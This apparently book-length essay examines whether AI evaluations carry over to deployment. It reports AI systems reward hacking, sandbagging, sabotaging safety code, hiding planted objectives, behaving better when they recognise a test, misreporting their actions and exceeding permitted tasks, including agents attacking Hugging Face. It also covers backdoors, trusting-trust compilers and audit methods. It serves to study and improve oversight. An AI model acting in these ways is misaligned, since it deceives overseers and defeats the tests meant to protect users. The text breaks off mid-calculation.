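Even with the right cases, testers have to decide how to score them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

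The way testers count cheating can change whether a task falls within a model's time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It succeeds honestly in 45, fails in 35, and in the other 20 gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 65 per cent if cheating counts as success, 45 per cent if it counts as failure, and 56 per cent if the testers leave those attempts out. Eight-hour tasks are within the model's time horizon by the first and third methods, but beyond it by the second.

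Someone who wants the work done should count cheating as failure. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated makes sense only if it would have done about as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on the hard ones. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program. That may interest a researcher who wants to know what the model can do, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as a measure of reliability.

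### Finding out how far tests carry over

None of these arguments establishes how often test results mislead people in practice, but researchers could measure that directly. For each of 100 different systems, they could publish a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate before anyone used the system, along with the setting the bound applied to and the rules for counting a failure. Independent reviewers could then judge a large random sample of each system's real cases. If the test results carried over to real use, no more than about five of the 100 failure rates should exceed their bounds. The study would have to include systems that did badly in testing, because a selection of the best results would contain too many lucky ones.

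If 30 rates were above their bounds, Baron and Shen would have to ask for much more than a good test record, and looking at which bounds failed might show what was missing. For example, the bounds might hold at the hospitals where the trials took place but fail elsewhere. If only three or four rates were above their bounds, across many kinds of system and setting, critics would find it harder to dismiss test records in general.

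Such evidence has accumulated slowly even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called the failure to document decades of experience a missed opportunity, and complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) still describes expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents will be extremely rare as "so often wrong".

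Reviewers in the study would also need much longer to answer the question for rare failures than for common ones. To confirm that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, they would need about 30,000 real cases without a failure. To confirm a rate below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million, and they would have to judge every one correctly.

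## Whether the developers built what they meant to build

A regulator who can't wait for 30 million real doses has to rely partly on the system's developers. He assumes that they meant well, that they were competent, and that training produced the system they intended. Outsiders can check each assumption, but every check leaves gaps. This difficulty arises even with ordinary programs that people can read.

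### Thompson's compiler

Suppose the hospital goes back to the older, written dosing program and pays someone to read every line. A compiler still has to translate those lines into the machine instructions that the computer runs, and hardly anyone reads those instructions. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained what a dishonest programmer could do at that step in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

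Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. Thompson began with a harmless consequence. To make the compiler accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11, programmers write the number 11 into the compiler's source code once and compile it. They can then replace the number in the source with the new symbol, because the new compiler already translates that symbol as 11. Every later version will still translate the symbol as 11, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

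An attacker can hide something worse in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which put both alterations back whenever the compiler translated its own source. He could then delete both from the source code. A reader would find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler, and recompiling them would not remove the secret password.

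Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this would rule out trusting almost any code, since even a programmer who wrote her own compiler would run it on someone else's chips. Thompson showed that reading source code is not enough if the reader can't trust the tools that process it, but there are other ways to check a compiler.

### Wheeler's check

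Henry Spencer briefly described a defense against the "trusting trust" attack on compilers in 1998. Wheeler (2010) worked out the details in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* and demonstrated the defense on a small C compiler.

Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code s. The person checking A also needs a second compiler, T, preferably by different authors. Let c(s, X) be the program that results from compiling s with compiler X. She then takes three steps:

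1. She compiles s with T. The result, c(s, T), consists of different instructions from A, because T translates in its own way. But if s really is A's source, c(s, T) should behave as A is supposed to.
2. She compiles s again, this time with c(s, T). Two compilers that behave alike should produce the same output from the same source, so she should now get exactly the file that an honest A would produce from s.
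3. She compares that file with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, then

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

A match means A contains nothing that is missing from its source. A never runs during these steps, so any malicious code in it cannot affect the result. Wheeler recommends first confirming that A can reproduce itself from s. A corrupted compiler can pass that test too, but if A fails it, the comparison in the third step won't work.

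The check depends on four assumptions. First, neither T, nor the machine it runs on, nor the program that compares the files contains hidden code that would affect this compilation in the same way as A's. Second, T gives the programming language the meaning that s relies on. Third, the settings that affect the output are the same each time. Fourth, the compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

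T needn't be a good compiler. It may be slow, and it may even contain some other attacker's code, provided that this code doesn't affect the result. To make shared tampering less likely, the checker can choose a T much older than A, or run T on a different kind of computer. As with Goldman's two auditors, the second compiler is valuable because it is independent, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

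Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), formally proves that the method works under its assumptions and applies it to four compilers. One is GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and another is a small compiler with planted malicious code.

A match doesn't show that A is harmless. If someone wrote the secret password openly into the source, both files would contain it and still match. But people could then find it by reading the source, a check that Thompson's attack had made useless. The match also covers only that copy of A, so a hospital with a different copy would have to compare it separately.

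### Hidden intentions in a trained network

A trained network's parameters correspond roughly to the machine instructions. The patient records, the training program and the random numbers it used are the nearest thing to source code. The regulator could ask for all of these, train the network again and compare the parameters.

He may well fail to get an exact match. Large training runs divide the arithmetic among many processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. These small differences can grow as training continues. He also couldn't replace the random numbers with his own, as Wheeler replaces one compiler with another, because two sound training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce networks that behave differently, as D'Amour's 50 image classifiers did.

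Even from an exact match, he would learn less than he would about a compiler. A reader can follow what a compiler does from its source, but can't tell what rules the network learned, even from all the patient records.

A dishonest trainer can exploit this. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide behaviour in a classifier so that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger report that black-box audits of language models with a planted loyalty to one politician did not detect the loyalty unless the auditors knew who the politician was, and seldom detected it even then.

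Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, the screening model gave its top rating to seven conversations, five of them planted. When one in 32 was planted, it gave the top rating to three, one of them planted.

These numbers are tiny. A sample of 100 would contain about three planted conversations at the lower rate, so the top rating probably missed most of them. But an investigator needs to find only one to start asking questions, and reading three flagged conversations takes minutes. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write training data that looks innocent. The method also assumes that the company hands over the data it really used.

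### What honest developers may not know

The company's engineers could tell the regulator everything they know and still be wrong about their system. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply provides code without mentioning that it has a security flaw.

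The researchers then asked the retrained model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a fairer measure of how common the effect was.

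Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user in each example had requested for a computer security class. The insecure code was the same as in the original examples, so the difference had to come from what the rest of each example implied about why someone would write it.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport instead of code (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In some of their models, up to 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This couldn't happen to the dosing network, which only outputs a number of milligrams. But a language model trained on careless medical advice might also become worse in ways that no medical test would measure.

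Researchers have proposed two explanations, which may both be right. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity in affected models that were also strong when a model processed text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening one of these patterns made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. On this account, a model learns from its original training text how different kinds of people write, and the bad examples shift it towards one kind.

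The other explanation, from Turner and Soligo's group, is that the broad change is easier to learn. The group could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but had to add a penalty for changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, the model learned the broad change, which fitted the examples with smaller adjustments to the parameters.

In all these experiments the researchers chose bad examples on purpose, which honest developers might never do. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied something closer to an accident in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models and that could be passed by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12 per cent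 of the time. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers had picked tasks they knew were easy to cheat on and had given the model text describing how. But a developer who missed a flaw in a scoring program would be in a similar position.

The team also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. This resembles the result with the computer security class. OpenAI's researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore an affected model. Developers can therefore correct the problem quite easily once they know about it, but tests of the task they trained for may never reveal it.

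Developers also make ordinary mistakes. A community post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, summarises a disclosure that OpenAI made in May 2026. Some training runs had accidentally used a model's written reasoning in deciding its rewards, against OpenAI's own policy. This can teach a model to leave its intentions out of what it writes. OpenAI discovered the mistake only after it had trained several generations of affected models, including GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. It said it saw no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, and it asked three outside organisations to review its analysis.

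### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught another problem before release. In September 2026, it described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than the previous one at doing only what the user has permitted. Later that month, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

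Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but had become worse at staying within limits, and that OpenAI still had to investigate why. The two changes may be connected. Training may have rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, which sometimes included a lack of permission. If so, the training that produced the persistence the engineers wanted also made the model worse at staying within limits.

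This episode supports the assumption that OpenAI's developers meant well and tested competently, at least on this occasion. The company looked for a fault, found it and gave up a planned release, which presumably cost it money. A company determined to hide bad news would have released the model, so this is the kind of track record that Goldman's accountant could use. But the episode counts against the assumption that OpenAI's training produces what the developers intend. The company had reported progress on the same quality only weeks earlier, and it could not immediately explain why the next version was worse.

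The more often training produces a fault, the more likely it is that a model that passes its tests still has that fault. Suppose a developer's tests catch 80 per cent of the models that have a certain fault and never reject a sound one. If training produces the fault in 5 per cent of models, about 1 per cent of those that pass will have it. If training produces it in 30 per cent, about 8 per cent of those that pass will. So a developer that keeps catching serious faults may have good tests, but its customers also have more reason to worry about the faults that the tests missed.

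In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI said of its own results that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it shelved the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). To find out whether OpenAI had removed the fault or only adjusted the model until it passed its tests, an outsider could run GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests, then on new ones that played no part in the adjustments. If 6.2 did well only on the old tests, the fault would probably still be there.

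### Blind audits

All the evidence about GPT-6.1 came from the company that made it. An outside auditor may find faults that a developer missed or concealed. Researchers have given auditors models with known faults to try to measure how often the auditors succeed.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit of this kind. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Four teams with different kinds of access tried to find the objective without knowing what it was, and three succeeded. It was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Lamerton and Roger add that methods for interpreting the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

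This result was encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas the dosing regulator doesn't know whether there is. Nobody can repeat such an audit with the same people, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a language model as the auditor so that audits could be repeated many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and further trained them not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor could question each model at length and then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

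| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many automatic attempts to have the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings that the target had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
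| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods were all black-box. Having the target write the user's next message worked especially well for the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers. These models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in their training. The auditor then compared how the target treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts with one of these models and 14 of 16 with another, but rarely found it through ordinary chat.

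Tools that used access to a model's internals helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference or did harm with the others. Changes meant to make the audited model more honest often led it to claim faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

This seems to count against the critics who say that someone has to look inside, but the tools may have been better than the auditor that used them. In one case, the target's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool showed internal features connected with the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the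 auditor. A human expert or a stronger model might have followed the clue.

How the researchers trained the targets mattered at least as much as the tools. Some targets learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group, which learned from documents and was trained less strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and was trained more strongly against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

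Nobody knows which group is more like a system with a natural fault. An honest company would not train its system to deny a fault, so the fault should be easier to find. However, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a deliberately trained behaviour changes a small part of a model and may leave clearer traces than one that emerges more diffusely.

An auditor with ten guesses also counts as successful if only one is right, so a regulator who received its report might have to investigate ten accusations to find the one that is true. The success rates don't show how often the auditor would accuse a sound model, because every target had a planted behaviour.

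Auditors did worse at detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues report that their auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Training the models briefly on correct answers worked better because it brought out the hidden ability, but this requires access to the parameters or a developer willing to do the training. The training also improved some honest models, so an auditor could mistake one for a sandbagger.

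"Black-box" covers a wide range of access in these experiments. An auditor can make a model continue plain text, or finish a reply she has begun, without seeing its parameters, but she needs control over the exact form of the input. Developers can withhold that control from the public and leave it with ordinary chat, which revealed the behaviour in only about a third of Sheshadri's audits.

### Checking what the developer says about its data

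Screening training data can reveal faults that black-box tests miss, but an auditor has to know she is looking at the real data. A dishonest dosing company could remove the suspicious records before handing over the rest.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways to catch this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In such a scheme, the company records everything that went into training, including the order of the patient records and the random numbers, and saves a copy of the parameters at regular intervals. It gives the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of all this, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single record. The regulator then picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each one from the saved parameters and the listed records, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

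Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the company used undeclared records in ten of them. If the regulator checks 300 at random, he has about a 97 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. If the company cheated in only one interval, his chance is 30 per cent. He also has to allow for small rounding differences, and a clever company might keep its changes within that allowance.

Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that requires no retraining. A network usually does slightly better on records it has just seen than on similar ones it hasn't, and the advantage fades as training goes on. The regulator can run each saved copy on the records the company says it used just before saving it. If the copy does no better on them than on other records, the company probably didn't use them at that point.

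All of this requires the company to keep detailed records and open them to the regulator. Patients might object, and a cryptographic method could in principle meet their objection. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the company proves that its network was trained on a particular set of records without showing the records to anyone. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system. For a network with ten million parameters, about as many as the dosing network, proving each round of training took about 15 minutes. At that rate, a million rounds would take about 29 years. The company would also have to agree to produce the proof.

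An outsider can establish without the developer's help that a model trained on certain data. Suppose a hospital suspects that a company will train a language model on its discharge letters. Before releasing the letters, the hospital makes up 1,000 random reference codes, picks one at random and prints it at the foot of every letter. Later, the hospital measures the probability the model assigns to each code. If the model never saw the letters, the printed code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues recommend tests of this form in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). They object to the more usual tests, which look for text that a model predicts unusually well, because nobody can say how well the model would have predicted the same text without having seen it.

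The hospital still needs the model's probabilities, which some developers don't provide. And a test like this can show only that the company used the letters. The regulator usually wants to know that the company used nothing except the records it declared, and he needs its cooperation to find that out.

Verifying training data has the same limit as verifying a compiler. Wheeler's check shows that a compiler matches its source, and these methods show that a network matches its declared training, but someone still has to judge whether that training was harmless. In the dosing company's case, an auditor with the genuine records and training instructions could find the line about study numbers. But an auditor of Betley's model could read all 6,000 examples, see that the code was insecure, and still not expect the model to say that AI should enslave humans.

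### What would settle the black-box question

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to a system's inner workings and information about how the developer built it. Goldwasser's proof largely confirms this for cases where the developer wants to deceive. Unless the proof's cryptographic assumptions are false, such a developer can plant behaviour that no efficient black-box test will detect.

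The proof leaves open how well black-box audits find faults when developers aren't hiding anything, but researchers could measure this. Developers have old versions of their systems with faults that they discovered late or by luck, and GPT-6.1 Astra might be a useful addition to these. An independent organiser could collect 50 such versions and mix them with 50 in which years of use had revealed no serious fault. Some auditors would get only black-box access, and others would also get the parameters and training data. All would have the same amount of time, and none would know how many of the systems were faulty. The organiser would count the faults each group found and the sound systems it wrongly reported as faulty.

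If the black-box auditors found all 50 faults and made few false accusations, the rule of three would put their rate of missed faults below about 6 per cent, for faults like these. A regulator might accept that for a system that recommends films, but probably not for one that recommends drug doses. If the black-box auditors found 20 faults and the auditors with inside access found 45, the regulator would have a strong reason to insist on inside access.

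The collection would contain only faults that somebody had already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. The organiser could partly correct for this by also having the auditors examine new systems, sealing their reports, and opening them five years later, when users would have found more faults.

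## Whether correct behaviour continues after release

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors examined it. A doctor who relies on the audit a year later assumes that its findings still hold. By then, the system, the patients or the system's behaviour when nobody is testing it may have changed, and each can change without the others.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A system can change while its name stays the same. The best-known evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on the same tasks. One task was to decide whether a number was prime. In the first results, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June.

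Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither the March nor the June version of GPT-4 could really test for primes, and that only its habitual guess had changed. Many people had concluded from a test of prime numbers that the model had become worse at mathematics. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tried both versions on 500 composite numbers, which have factors other than 1 and themselves. The March version called nearly all of these prime, and the June version called nearly everything composite.

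Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the full set fell from 84.0 per cent to 51.1 per cent between March and June. Calling every number composite would give about the same score as the June version's. If the March version still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must also have got about 70 per cent of the composites right, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime".

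The results probably disagreed because the two sets of composites differed in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, but about 95 per cent of the composites in the range Chen's team used have such a factor. The March version could probably recognise easy composites, such as even numbers, and guessed on the hard ones.

The June version had also stopped showing its work. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. It may have kept whatever ability it had, and a differently worded prompt might have revealed it. But a hospital whose software relied on the old behaviour would still have had a problem. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on the same numbers, so people had to test again after an update to find out whether it had made things better or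 worse.

### Changes that nobody intended

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like being agreed with. Together, the changes weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

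The update looked good in OpenAI's pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. A clinic that had assessed GPT-4o in March and used it that Saturday would have been using a different model with the same name.

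A system's behaviour can also change while every parameter stays the same. Developers usually give a language model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before it receives the user's message. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its process for reviewing prompts.

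This is xAI's own account of its failure, and The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had explained a February incident the same way. If the account is right, a technician who compared Grok's parameters with an approved copy that morning would have found no difference. The hospital therefore has to check the instructions and any software around the model, as well as the parameters. Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where outsiders can read them but can't confirm that the chatbot is using them.

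### Is the service running the model it names?

Many hospitals would not have a copy of the parameters. They would send patients' records to a company's servers and get text back. That company might not be the developer, since many firms sell access to other firms' models. It could save money by running a cheaper model or by storing each parameter less precisely. A cryptographic proof could rule this out in principle, but *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 method that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image network, and uses statistics instead.

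Their test requires a trusted copy of the model, or samples from one. The auditor sends the same questions many times to the copy and to the service, then measures how often answers agree. Suppose that for one patient, the trusted copy answers 6 milligrams 80 per cent of the time and 5 milligrams the rest of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the copy agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and so does one answer from each. The distance between them is

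0.68 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.18.

If the service gave each answer as often as the copy does, the distance would be zero. For longer answers, the auditor counts the positions where two texts match. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, she repeats the calculation with two samples from the trusted copy.

With 25 questions and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models that Gao's team had altered. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, so a typical alteration would still escape nearly a quarter of the time. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A positive result doesn't show that a provider cheated, since a badly implemented setting can have the same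 effect. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that the company did not see the results before publication.)

The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller to study Gemini's medical knowledge might have been studying another model. The paper also warns that a service that passes the test may later run a different model.

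A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the answers that customers then receive as a mixture,

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of the real model's answers, R is the substitute's, and ε is the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. Their method asks the service for random numbers, because each model has its own biases when it makes them up. Suppose 1 per cent of the real model's answers look odd by some measure, and 41 per cent of the substitute's do. If 5 per cent of the service's answers look odd, the substitute is probably handling about

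(0.05 − 0.01) / (0.41 − 0.01) = 10 per cent

of the requests. The method also calculates in advance how many requests the auditor will need. Under favourable conditions, the number grows roughly in inverse proportion to ε, so catching a provider that replaces 1 per cent of its answers takes about ten times as many requests as catching one that replaces 10 per cent.

Doctors rarely ask a dosing system for random numbers, however, so a dishonest provider might recognise such requests and send them all to the real model. An auditor can make that harder by sending the kind of requests that customers normally send. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this and measures how surprising each answer would be if the real model had written it. Differences in settings between honest providers tend to make all answers slightly more or less surprising, whereas a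 provider that uses another model for some requests produces a few answers that stand out from the rest.

When a substitute handled 10 per cent of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and conditions. For each of 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 7 per cent of simulated audits. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao's, detected no substitutes in the same comparison once they had to tolerate honest differences in settings.

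However, the new method also had no power to detect the substitution in one combination, where the developer's own platform served the previous version of the same model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help. This is a serious gap for a hospital that wants to know whether it is getting version 4 or version 3. The auditor also needs the real model's parameters, so an outsider can't use the method on a model whose developer keeps them secret.

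### When the patients change

Even if the hospital establishes that it has the approved system, its patients may differ from those in the trial. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, and its different forms need different remedies.

In the earlier example, the dosing system was right for 99 per cent of patients with healthy kidneys and 60 per cent of those with failing kidneys. With 10 per cent of patients in the second group, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. If the hospital opens a kidney unit and that group grows to 30 per cent, the figure falls to

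(0.7 × 99) + (0.3 × 60) = 87.3 per cent.

The right dose for each patient is the same as before, and only the mix of patients has changed. A hospital that knows both success rates can do this calculation before the unit opens and decide that doctors should set the doses there themselves.

The new antibiotic causes a different problem because it changes the right dose. A patient who would have needed 6 milligrams now needs 4. If her record doesn't mention the antibiotic, it looks like the records of patients who need 6, so the hospital could compare every age, weight and blood test with the trial's and find nothing unusual. The hospital would learn of the problem only when patients bled. If the record mentions the antibiotic, the hospital can at least program the system to refuse a dose when the record lists an unfamiliar drug.

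Relying on a system can also change the conditions it works in. Once doctors follow a system's recommendations, new records no longer show what they would have prescribed on their own. If the developer trains the next version on those records, it learns partly from the old one's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. Such changes take months in a hospital, but a system that acts by itself can change its own conditions within minutes.

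### Long runs without supervision

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that acts through tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Each action affects what the agent encounters next. After running for a day, an agent may have written files, installed programs and received replies from people, in a combination no tester tried.

Long runs would be risky even if every step were as reliable as in the tests. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being acceptable and the steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them are all acceptable is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may build on an early mistake for hours, which makes the consequences worse, or it may notice the mistake and repair it.

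The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 agent runs, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. At 8 per cent, 20 similar runs would have about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one unsanctioned action. How much that matters depends on how harmful the actions were, which the count does not measure.

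In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

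Assessing one of these agents alone would have revealed little about what hundreds would do together. Agents that share a model, or read each other's messages, can all make the same error, so 700 agents should not be counted as 700 independent judgments that the attack was acceptable. The agents broke in during a test, so the assessment itself harmed an outside company. Making test conditions more realistic, so that the results carry over better to ordinary use, may also give agents more opportunity to do real damage.

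OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, partly because it tended to go beyond the task it was permitted to do. Developers can test for this before release, but a system has more ways to exceed its task when it runs for longer and has more tools.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Santos-Grueiro counts a system as evaluation-aware only if its behaviour depends on signs of a test. Most published measurements use a weaker criterion, such as whether a model can recognise a test or mentions that it might be in one. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would outside one, just as an honest employee who recognises a mystery shopper treats them like any other customer.

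In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. A direct question may reveal knowledge that a model wouldn't otherwise use, so these scores don't show how often models consider, without being asked, that they might be in a test.

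Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI on that question in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when the researchers added the idea that this was a test, and more when they removed it.

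Anthropic reported similar results in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). In about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Developers have since replaced all these models, and the rates for newer ones could be quite different.

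The effect on a test result depends on both recognition and the change in behaviour. Suppose a model takes a covert action 1 per cent of the time if it thinks it is being tested, and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a rate of

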